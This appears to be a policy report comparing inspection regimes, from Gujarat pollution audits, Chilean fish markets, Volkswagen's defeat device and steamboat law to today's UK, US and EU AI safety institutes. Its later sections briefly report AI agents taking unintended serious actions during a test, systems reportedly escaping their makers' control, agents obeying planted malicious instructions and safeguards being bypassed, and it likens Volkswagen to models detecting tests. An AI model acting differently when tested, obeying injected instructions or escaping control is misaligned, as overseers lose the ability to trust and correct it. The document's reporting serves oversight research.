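Since 1996, many factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The factories paid these auditors themselves, as steamboat owners paid their inspectors before 1852. The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable, even though auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. A plant paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost around 40,000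 rupees to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and moved about half of them, at random, to a new system for two years:

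- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to pay for real measurements.
- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the rechecks earned more.

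The researchers also had the colleges recheck a sample of plants under the old system, and found that the old audits were badly inaccurate. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, but the rechecks found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported a reading as legal 29% of the time.

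The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly for plants it was assigned than for plants that hired it, so the improvement did not come from finding better auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new system, since a suspicious number of particle readings still fell just under the limit.

The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much readings vary between plants. For organic waste in water, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre, where the average was 191 and the legal limit 30. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest reports put pressure mainly on the dirtiest plants because the regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer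 than 10% of cases where pollution was just over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants that stayed in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. They also changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each contributed, though the auditors' readings rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began. The reform ran for only two years, and over a longer period the colleges that rechecked the readings might have started colluding with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues estimated the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, but they call these estimates far from definitive. 3ie, a research funder that supported the study, credits it with improving Gujarat's audit system.

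### Twice as many inspections

The Gujarat regulator also had its own inspectors, who could visit any plant. In a second experiment, run alongside the audit reform, the researchers doubled the inspection rate for some plants and required the extra visits to be chosen at random. These plants complied only slightly more than the others, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018).

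The extra visits were random, and most went to plants that officials had been ignoring for good reason. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they concentrated on those they suspected. Half the plants got less than one inspection a year, while the plants that officials expected to be dirtiest could get ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose. A visit to a plant slightly over the limit rarely led to a serious penalty, so it gave the owner little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

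Duflo and colleagues fitted a model of the regulator's choices to the experiment and calculated that inspections chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The figure depends on the model being right, since nobody ran that comparison directly. Officials can do better than random selection even if most of their picks are wrong. Suppose ten plants out of a hundred are gross polluters and an inspectorate can visit twenty. Random selection will reach two of the ten on average, while an official who is right 30% of the time will reach six.

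In Gujarat, letting officials choose which plants to inspect evidently gained more from their local knowledge than it lost to any favouritism. The officials still knew fairly little about how much each plant polluted, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. Johnson and colleagues similarly calculated that OSHA, the US federal workplace safety agency, could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of visits by using data to pick the workplaces where a visit would help most. Choosing the workplaces likely to have the most injuries would have done nearly as well.

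### Fish sellers who learned the schedule

Chile's government bans the sale of Pacific hake, the fish that poorer Chileans eat most, every September while it breeds. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, randomly varied which markets government inspectors visited, how often they came and whether they followed a predictable schedule. To find out what happened when no inspector was there, they sent "mystery shoppers", trained surveyors who posed as customers and tried to buy hake.

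Inspection reduced illegal fish sales but did not end them. Visits on a predictable schedule became less effective as sellers moved their sales to other days and markets. Frequent visits were also less effective than occasional ones. Many sellers had begun selling the fish out of sight, and those who saw inspectors more often learned sooner how to hide it.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain this with a model of what a seller stands to gain. Suppose she earns $10 a day from hake and the fine is $50. Selling openly pays as long as she thinks the chance of a visit is below one in five. If she can spend $2 a day to keep the fish in a cooler, which inspectors check only 40% of the time, she earns $8 before fines, and the expected fine reaches $8 only when the chance of a visit is two in five. The inspectorate would then need to visit twice as often to deter her. Each visit makes another seem more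 likely, but it also teaches her where inspectors are less likely to look.

Inspection can also lose its effect outside fisheries. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite an earlier scheme to punish nurses who neglected their duties, which worked at first but had no effect after 18 months because health officials had learned to undermine it. A trial that lasts only a few months may therefore overstate how well any new inspection method works. In Chile, a campaign asking customers not to buy hake in September was almost as cost-effective as inspection, and the government chose to expand it.

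The Chilean result is compatible with the one from Gujarat, though it can look like an argument for random inspection, because the two concern different decisions. An inspectorate can let its officials choose where to go, which improved results in Gujarat, and still keep sellers from predicting when inspectors will come, which improved results in Chile.

### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

American regulators tested new cars for pollution on rollers in a laboratory, running each car through a set pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed because their software detected the test and turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. The EPA also tested a few dozen cars a year that were already on the road, and manufacturers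 tested more, but these tests showed nothing wrong either.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group that helped find the problem, had expected diesel cars sold in the United States to meet the strict American limits. It knew that diesels in Europe polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, and it wanted to show European legislators that diesels could meet tighter limits than Europe's. In November 2012 it asked for proposals to test some diesels sold in the United States. A team at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

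The team tested three cars between March and May 2013, according to a timeline from the university's emissions laboratory (CAFEE, 2019). They fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them around Californian cities and, in one case, nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Two of the cars were also tested on rollers at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the results in May 2014.

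On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides by 15 to 35 times and the other by 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW X5, was on average at or below the limit. Without the BMW result, Volkswagen could have blamed the equipment or the driving conditions. The laboratory tests also helped rule out these explanations, because the team could compare the same cars' emissions on the official test and on the road.

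The measurements revealed a gap but not its cause. EPA staff were in the audience when the team presented its findings in San Diego that spring, according to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014*. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. Its engineers did not admit the deception to Californian officials until 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the report, when the regulators had done further testing. The university could measure any car it could get hold of, but only a government with the power to punish the company was able to get an explanation.

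The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September. It alleged that the software was in cars from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen had therefore been selling such cars for several years before anyone outside the company compared their emissions on the road with those in the laboratory. About half a million of the cars were in the United States, and Volkswagen faced a recall of 11 million worldwide, according to the campaign group Transport & Environment.

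Regulators had reason to suspect the trick was possible, because in 1998 researchers from the same university had helped expose similar devices in truck engines made by Caterpillar and Cummins. Portable equipment made road testing practical, and it did not require a large team. A later study by ICCT (2014) covered 15 cars and 97 trips, and most of its European data came from members of the European Commission's working group on road testing. So people close to European regulators were measuring cars on the road before the scandal, while the official approval test was still done in a laboratory.

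More tests of the same kind would not have caught Volkswagen, because every car would have passed. AI developers face a similar problem with models that can detect when they are being tested.

### What carries over to a new industry

The number of inspections matters, since a single visit in California seems to have made a workplace safer for years. But Gujarat allows a nearly direct comparison between more inspections and more independent auditors, because the same regulator tried both reforms in the same period. Doubling inspections at random did little. Changing who chose, paid and rechecked the auditors reduced the worst pollution, even though they still made three visits a year. This is good evidence that independence can matter more than the number of inspections, although neither reform brought many more plants within the legal limit.

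These lessons apply best to industries that resemble those in the trials. Researchers needed hundreds of sites and a harm common enough to count. Randomly assigning inspections among the five investment banks that the SEC supervised would have shown very little, and no trial of ordinary length could show whether inspection prevents a disaster that happens once in thirty years. In such industries, experiments can still test whether inspectors find faults and report them honestly, but not whether their work prevents a disaster.

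The Gujarat reform also needed two things that a new industry may lack. The government had to be able to impose an auditor on a plant, whereas a company under a voluntary agreement can decline the one it is offered. The reform also needed a second group of competent people to recheck the auditors' work, and Gujarat had engineering colleges with long experience of sampling smoke and waste water. Where only a handful of experts know how to test a product, and most of them work for the companies that make it, rechecking may be harder to arrange than the inspection itself.

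## Which conditions separated the successes from the failures?

Comparing historical cases is the best available method when an industry has too few sites for a randomised trial. The table scores ten cases on seven conditions that might explain why some did better than others.

The lead is the time from the first trained inspectors to the start of fast growth, and the last two columns show the two tests of success. Steamboats have two rows because the 1852 law replaced a much weaker one. The nuclear test ban has no row because nobody has carried out an inspection under it.

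| Case | Lead | Something to count | Tested method first | Access without goodwill | Money grows with industry | Keeps its experts | Does not promote the industry | Someone needs the assurance | Found faults | Kept up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | 13 years ahead | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Unclear | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Recombinant DNA | No inspectors | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
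| Fertility clinics, 1985–91 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Old industry | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drones | 1 to 2 years behind, at least | Partly | No | Partly | No | Unclear | Partly | No | No | No |
| Steamboats, 1838 law | No trained inspectors | Yes | Yes, but unused | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
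| Steamboats, 1852 law | Over 25 years behind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Offshore drilling to 2010 | Not trained for deep water | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Investment banks | Banks already large | Partly | No | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Commercial spaceflight | None for passenger safety | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Too early | Too early |

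Many of these scores are judgment calls. Four rows count as successes, all with reservations: nuclear safeguards, fertility clinics, chemical weapons and steamboats after 1852. Nuclear inspectors did well with declared material but missed Iraq's secret programme. Fertility clinics are the weakest case, because a lack of scandals does not prove that the inspections uncovered anything. The early handling of recombinant DNA counts as a failure here because inspectors discovered none of the known violations, although Vermeer reports that it is widely regarded as a success.

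Ten cases are too few to prove that any of the seven yes-or-no conditions, which allow 128 combinations, caused success. But a single success without a condition shows that it is not essential, and a single failure with it shows that it is not sufficient.

### Something to count

In all four successes, inspectors had something to count, such as kilograms of plutonium, clinics at known addresses, declared weapons stores or boats at a dock. They had much less to count with recombinant DNA. Vermeer classes genetic engineering as a technology with physical assets that governments can control. That description fits trials on patients, but it fits laboratory research less well because researchers can copy a plasmid overnight and hand it to the laboratory next door.

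Vermeer's account of encryption is better evidence for this condition. For about two decades the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined users abroad got it anyway, since software has no physical form for customs officers to stop at a border. There is some evidence that American companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Weakened versions made for export also left security holes, and researchers found some as late as 2023 in a radio standard that emergency services use.

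Offshore drilling is the case that fits worst. Regulators knew where the rigs were and could fly out to them, but they didn't know how to judge what the crews were doing. On this evidence, regulators need to be able to count the sites, but they also need to know how to judge the work done there.

Ease of monitoring is the condition that dominates arguments about copying nuclear inspection for artificial intelligence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear governance for AI. A common objection to an "IAEA for AI" is that software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Some writers would therefore count the specialised chips that developers need. One thinks this could make checking an AI treaty about as hard as the nuclear problems that inspectors have already managed. Others point out that chips are harder to detect than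 uranium because they aren't radioactive. They also see no nuclear parallel to the release of a trained model, which could undermine controls on chips. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

### A tested method

The successes and failures in the table differ most clearly in their inspection methods. Every success had a tested procedure before the legal duty to inspect began, and none of the failures had one in use. Among the failures, the SEC had a capital test that could not detect a run on a bank, and the offshore regulator had no rule for how crews should test a well.

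These scores involve some hindsight, because people tend to call a method tested once it has worked. That criticism mostly doesn't apply to Bache's boiler test, since he described it long before Congress made a version of it compulsory.

Bache's test method already existed when the 1838 steamboat law was passed, but the law left it out and failed, so a method has to be compulsory as well as available. The 1838 and 1852 laws allow an unusually close comparison because they covered the same rivers and the same kind of boiler. But the 1852 law, which required the test, also brought in salaries, licences and the power to refuse a certificate, so we can't tell how much the test alone contributed.

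American drug regulation, which is not in the table, gives some support for this pattern. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dates from 1906, has had to approve new drugs since 1938, and has also judged whether they work since 1962. Its main tool is the randomised trial. According to Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, an essay by a former FDA employee, parts of the industry had already begun using such trials before 1962, and the FDA's demand for them made them standard. The agency required companies to use a method that scientists already trusted.

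### Access, and who needs the assurance

Firm legal access is neither necessary nor sufficient for successful inspection, at least in the early years. Inspectors of chemical weapons sites, and of steamboats after 1852, had it. Fertility inspectors had no legal right of entry, but doctors let them in for six years. Offshore inspectors had full access and still failed.

The most effective form of access may be a veto over sales. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter points out in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that most agencies can act only after a product is on the market, by seizing goods or fining the company, while the FDA can keep a drug from being sold at all. He thinks this gives the FDA far more influence than its budget would suggest, because a company that wants to sell a drug has to bring the agency its evidence. The FAA likewise knew most about the drone flights that needed its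 permission. But a veto does little if the regulator has no method for judging what it reviews, as the offshore regulator's quick approval of BP's plan showed.

The fertility inspectors managed without a legal right of access because doctors facing a possible ban badly needed someone to vouch for them. Countries that sold reactors needed to know that their uranium was not going into bombs, and governments that gave up chemical weapons needed to know that their neighbours had done the same.

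Investment banks are the worst fit for the idea that inspection succeeds when someone needs its assurance. They needed a supervisor to satisfy a European rule, but a lenient one would do. Steamboat owners before 1852 needed a certificate, and they shopped around for a lenient inspector. The need for assurance seems to help only when the party that needs it would be harmed by a false assurance and can recognize one. Steamboat passengers would have been harmed, but they could not tell a good certificate from a bad one.

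Insurers look well placed to play this role, since they pay when things go wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes some insurers that enforced safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research, and others that underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout expects insurance to work best against catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the firm's customers, because ordinary competition does little to prevent them. For advanced AI, he thinks this would take a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably with one specialised insurer. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not pay for the research.

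In all four successes, inspectors had firm access to what they inspected, or someone needed their findings to be accurate. Steamboat inspectors had access by law, fertility inspectors had anxious doctors who needed accurate findings, and nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors had some of both. A voluntary scheme, such as those most AI safety institutes run, has to rely on someone needing accurate findings.

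### Money and user fees

None of the four successes had funding that reliably grew with the industry. The IAEA's safeguards budget eventually stopped growing in real terms, and members of the chemical weapons treaty paid late from the first year. Among the failures, offshore drilling fits this condition well, since the number of inspectors hardly changed as the industry moved into deep water. The 1838 steamboat law fits worst, since its fees grew automatically with the number of boats but rewarded lenient inspectors.

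The FDA is the best-studied modern example of fee funding. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the agency to review their applications. By 2002 the FDA had about 77% more reviewers, according to GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002). The median time to approve a standard drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. However, the approval time for standard drugs with a completely new active ingredient rose from about 13 months to 20 after 1998.

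People disagree about why reviews got faster. The Cato Institute's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* lists three explanations: the FDA had more money, the fees gave its staff new reasons to hurry, or politicians used the fees to control it. Cato, a libertarian think tank, saw little evidence that budgets had affected review speed before the fees. But Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff. The amount of money seemed to matter much more than where it came from.

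The conditions attached to the fees caused problems. The FDA could spend the money only on reviewing drugs and similar medical products, and it had to keep up its own spending on those reviews. Work on food and medical devices therefore shrank as a share of the budget. GAO also found that some reviewers had skipped training to meet the new targets, and that scientists were leaving the FDA faster than they were leaving comparable federal agencies.

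The targets may have harmed safety. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later, including withdrawals and severe warnings. In earlier work, reported by the Harvard News Office (2008), Carpenter put their risk of withdrawal at two to three times that of drugs approved in the months after the deadline. The FDA disputed that work. Drugs that miss a deadline may differ from those that meet it, so the comparison is only suggestive.

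The overall withdrawal figures are weaker evidence. GAO found that the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons rose from 1.56% for those approved in 1993–96 to 5.34% for those approved in 1997–2000. But when it compared the eight years before the fees with the eight years after, the share rose only from 3.10% to 3.47%. The FDA replied that this was no real increase, which is a reasonable reading given how few drugs were withdrawn.

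The FDA has since become much more dependent on fees. They made up 42.5% of its drug centre's budget in 2006, according to the National Academies, and more than 70% of its human drug budget by fiscal year 2025, according to *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026). Congress must renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates the terms with the industry in private. It also holds public meetings, but in the most recent round that Ziaks and colleagues studied, 45 of the 54 people or organisations attending had ties to drug companies.

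The fees did not make the FDA independent of politicians either. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026), a commentary by a Harvard law student, notes that the Trump administration laid off nearly 3,500 FDA employees in July 2025, and that the agency stops collecting fees during government shutdowns. Politicians can also limit the fees themselves. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026) records that a 2026 rule set fixed caps on the service fees American nuclear operators pay their regulator, as a presidential order required.

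The fees have still made the FDA a stronger agency. Its headcount more than doubled between 2008 and 2019, and an Asterisk article credits the fees with more thorough factory inspections as well as quicker reviews. Fees help with the second test because they let oversight keep up with growth. Their effect on the first test depends on who sets the terms. In 2002, Congress began letting the fees pay for checks after a drug goes on sale. In Gujarat, factories' auditors became more honest once their pay came from a central pool. Both examples fit Stein and colleagues' advice to fund AI testing with a mixture of public money and industry fees.

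### Careers and the job of promoting an industry

Offshore drilling also fits the condition on pay and careers, since oil companies outbid the government for engineers. The chemical weapons inspectorate fits worst, because it has coped despite making its experts leave after a fixed time. Keeping experts helps, and probably matters most in fields where nobody outside the industry can train replacements.

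Separating promotion from inspection hardly distinguishes the successes from the failures. The offshore regulator and NIH had the conflicting jobs of promotion and inspection, and both were reluctant to enforce. But the IAEA has also had to promote nuclear technology since 1957, and it did better than most. The SEC failed even though it had no duty to promote investment banks.

The inspector's distance from the people being inspected seems to matter more. American banks with state charters are a good test because state and federal supervisors take turns examining them on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators*, a study of these banks, found that federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state supervisors did. Both examined the same banks, so the difference came from the supervisors. States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures, though this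 is weaker evidence because it compares different states.

### Does an early start matter?

Only nuclear safeguards clearly had trained inspectors at work before their industry took off, so there is very little evidence on whether an early start helps. Steamboat inspectors started more than 25 years late and still reduced the number of explosions. The FDA got its power to approve drugs when the industry was already well established, and other countries later copied it. An early start is therefore not essential, and it does not guarantee success, since the IAEA had been inspecting for 29 years when Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was discovered.

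Many people can still die when regulators start late. On the western rivers, boiler explosions killed 1,557 people between 1839 and 1852. Langlois and colleagues credit the 1852 law with a 65% cut in explosions, and the same percentage cut in deaths from 1839 would have saved roughly 1,000 people. This estimate is crude because better pumps and gauges arrived only around 1850 and the number of people killed per explosion varied a lot.

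An early start helps mainly by giving inspectors time to develop a method before they need it. The IAEA used its quiet early years to do this, while the chemical weapons inspectors could learn from armies in a few months. A regulator with no older field to borrow from needs to start earlier, and it will probably waste some of that time.

### Low hazard, disaster and luck

Some of the successes may have come from a hazard that was low from the start rather than from these conditions. Low hazard probably accounts for most of the good record of recombinant DNA, and it may also make the record of the fertility clinics look better. It can't explain why steamboat explosions became rarer, or why inspectors managed to check nerve agent stores on time.

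Disasters prompted many of the reforms but did not ensure they were effective. Explosions that killed hundreds of people led to the weak steamboat law of 1838, and the death of SpaceShipTwo's copilot led to no rules on passenger safety.

Congress gave the FDA power over new drugs in 1938, a year after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 Americans. In 1962, severe birth defects caused abroad by the sedative thalidomide led to a second law. According to Asterisk, Carpenter thinks the FDA and its allies in Congress did more to bring about both laws than the disasters did. The agency had been asking for more power before 1937. In 1962 its bill was struggling until a Senate subcommittee leaked the story of Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had not approved thalidomide. The *Washington Post* published the story in July, and the bill was law by October.

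The Cato Institute (2024) objects that the FDA learned what thalidomide did at the same time as the public. Kelsey's caution did keep the drug off the American market, but the FDA did not detect the birth defects. It was partly lucky, and it built much of its reputation on that episode. The share of Americans who thought the agency did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006, after it had been slow to act on the heart risks of the painkiller Vioxx.

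Three of the four successes followed a catastrophe, even where regulators started early. Civilian nuclear power came after Hiroshima, and the chemical weapons treaty came after decades of gas attacks. Only the fertility clinics got their inspectors without a catastrophe, and there the threat of a ban may have had the same effect. Several of the writers Hatz reviewed contrast the shared alarm of 1945 with today's disagreement over the risks of AI.

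Political luck decided some cases before any inspector started work. Hatz cites the argument that the nuclear treaty of 1968 became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. A 1946 American plan for international control had failed because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to protect the American lead. The chemical weapons commission had two extra years to prepare because governments were slow to ratify the treaty. Enoch Powell's bill to stop embryo research failed only because it ran out of time. If it had passed, the fertility inspectors would have had no embryo research to license.

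## How do today's AI safety institutes compare?

Governments set up AI safety institutes without waiting for a disaster, but only after the industry began growing rapidly with OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Britain opened its institute a year later, and the United States announced one the same month. The European Union's AI Office followed in 2024, though it could not enforce the rules for the most capable models until August 2026. Steamboat inspection had a longer delay, of more than 25 years, but boilers changed much more slowly than AI models do.

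The table shows the three bodies as they stood in early December 2026.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Very small, with recent departures | More than 125 in 2025, only some of them working on AI safety |
| Money | About $80 million a year, with another £120 million announced in October | Up to $10 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
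| Legal powers | None | None of its own | Can demand information, evaluate and restrict models, and fine developers |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can compel it |
| Publications | Regular test results and a report on trends | Stopped by August 2026 | Mainly guidance and a code of practice |
| Leadership | Two directors | An acting director with another full-time job | A Commission official |

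### The UK AI Security Institute

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American centre's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's, which makes the British budget roughly $80 million a year, or a little over £60 million. The British government promised its institute another £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If that money is spread over three years, it would raise the institute's annual budget by about two-thirds.

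Britain's institute has spent its money mostly on hiring people who can test models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing leading technical specialists into government even though companies pay more. Its testers have found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. It also wrote Inspect, free software for running tests, which several other national institutes and independent testers now use.

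The institute publishes much of what it learns. In December 2025 it pooled the results of its first two years of testing in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, but doing so was getting harder. Of two models released six months apart, the newer one's safeguards against biological misuse took about 40 times as long to get past. In May 2026 the institute reported that the length of hacking task the best models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well above that trend.

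Some of the AI Security Institute's work does not depend on companies' voluntary cooperation, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. The institute found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. As that gap narrows, early access to closed models gives the government less time to prepare before similar abilities become available to everyone.

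The institute has also had a safety failure. In the summer of 2026 it was one of three organisations, with OpenAI and Anthropic, that reported AI agents taking serious actions nobody had intended. Narayan (2026) explains in *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, that the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access for a test. It stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. It is now restricting internet access, monitoring tests as they run and isolating the agents more securely. Testing AI agents can cause the kind of accident the testers are looking for, a risk nuclear inspectors do not usually face. The institute's open disclosure of the incident is some evidence that it would be frank about other people's failures.

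The UK institute's legal position has not changed since it opened. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that make the most powerful models. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). By mid-November, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the institute still had no power to make a company share a model.

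Ministers have so far considered using a cyber security bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The bill mainly covers essential services such as hospitals and energy companies, so it would not obviously give the institute a right to test models. Narayan, who has no power to stop a release, told developers that day, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

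On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. He asked companies to be open about the risks and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also wants international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and the institute is to publish proposed standards for the G20 group of large economies. The only bill he promised to pass was the one on cyber security.

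### Seventeen days without new models

In September 2026 the White House Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute any new models until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an unnamed senior official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The administration wanted to be sure that American computer systems were secure before any partner received the models.

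Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model only to certain American organisations. Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have access. British officials could only negotiate for it.

The administration soon changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that American developers could again share models with Britain's institute before release. By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, the institute had gone 17 days without access. On 12 October, Narayan confirmed that it was evaluating the latest models.

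US reactor sales helped the IAEA gain access for its nuclear inspectors, but in 2026 the United States briefly blocked access for AI inspectors. A British law requiring companies to submit models would not fully solve this problem, because an American developer that had to choose between the two governments would probably obey its own. Britain could threaten to keep an untested model off the British market, but carrying out the threat would deny the model to British customers.

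Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should depend less on testing before release. They want it to help build a British industry of private AI testers, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. Britain's national accreditation body could certify the firms, and the institute could make Inspect a common standard. It could also study neglected subjects such as how to trace the actions of AI agents.

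This is sensible advice for an institute that may lose access to models again, and shared methods would outlast any one agreement. However, an institute responsible for the growth of British testing firms would have a reason to overlook their mistakes. Private testers would also need access, which most companies grant on their own terms.

### The US centre

The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department.

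Companies have always given the US institute access to their models voluntarily. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let it test major new models before and after release. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary pact. ABC News notes that his administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies.

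The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head while keeping his other job, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems. One of the best known, from September 2025, found that agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were about 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they encountered. That gave companies a practical reason to be careful with DeepSeek's models. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Without them, outsiders can't judge whether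 the centre is testing well, or whether it would be equally blunt about an American company.

Congress set the centre's budget at up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that figure insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, more than the British institute had at the time. He withdrew that amendment and another that would have removed the bill's cap on the number of specialist technical staff. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes him admitting that nobody could yet know how much money the centre needed.

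Croy raised the same difficulty about Collingridge's advice, but it is a weaker excuse here because the British institute offers a rough guide to what serious testing costs. Congress would also have to appropriate any money the bill authorises, which it does separately each year. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

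OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may want a competent tester whose approval its customers would trust. It might equally prefer a small federal body it knows to a stricter regulator.

### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate process for testing models with strong hacking abilities. A small group of national security agencies writes secret tests. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The government can then ask the developer for access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the company releases it to its first outside users.

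The first users are "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, who can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Developers take part voluntarily. The government finished the testing framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the tests are.

There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. Publishing the hacking tasks that worry the NSA would help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on those tasks. The NSA also knows things about hacking that a new civilian body would take years to learn. By drawing on that knowledge, the order follows the successful cases, where inspectors borrowed a method from people who already had one.

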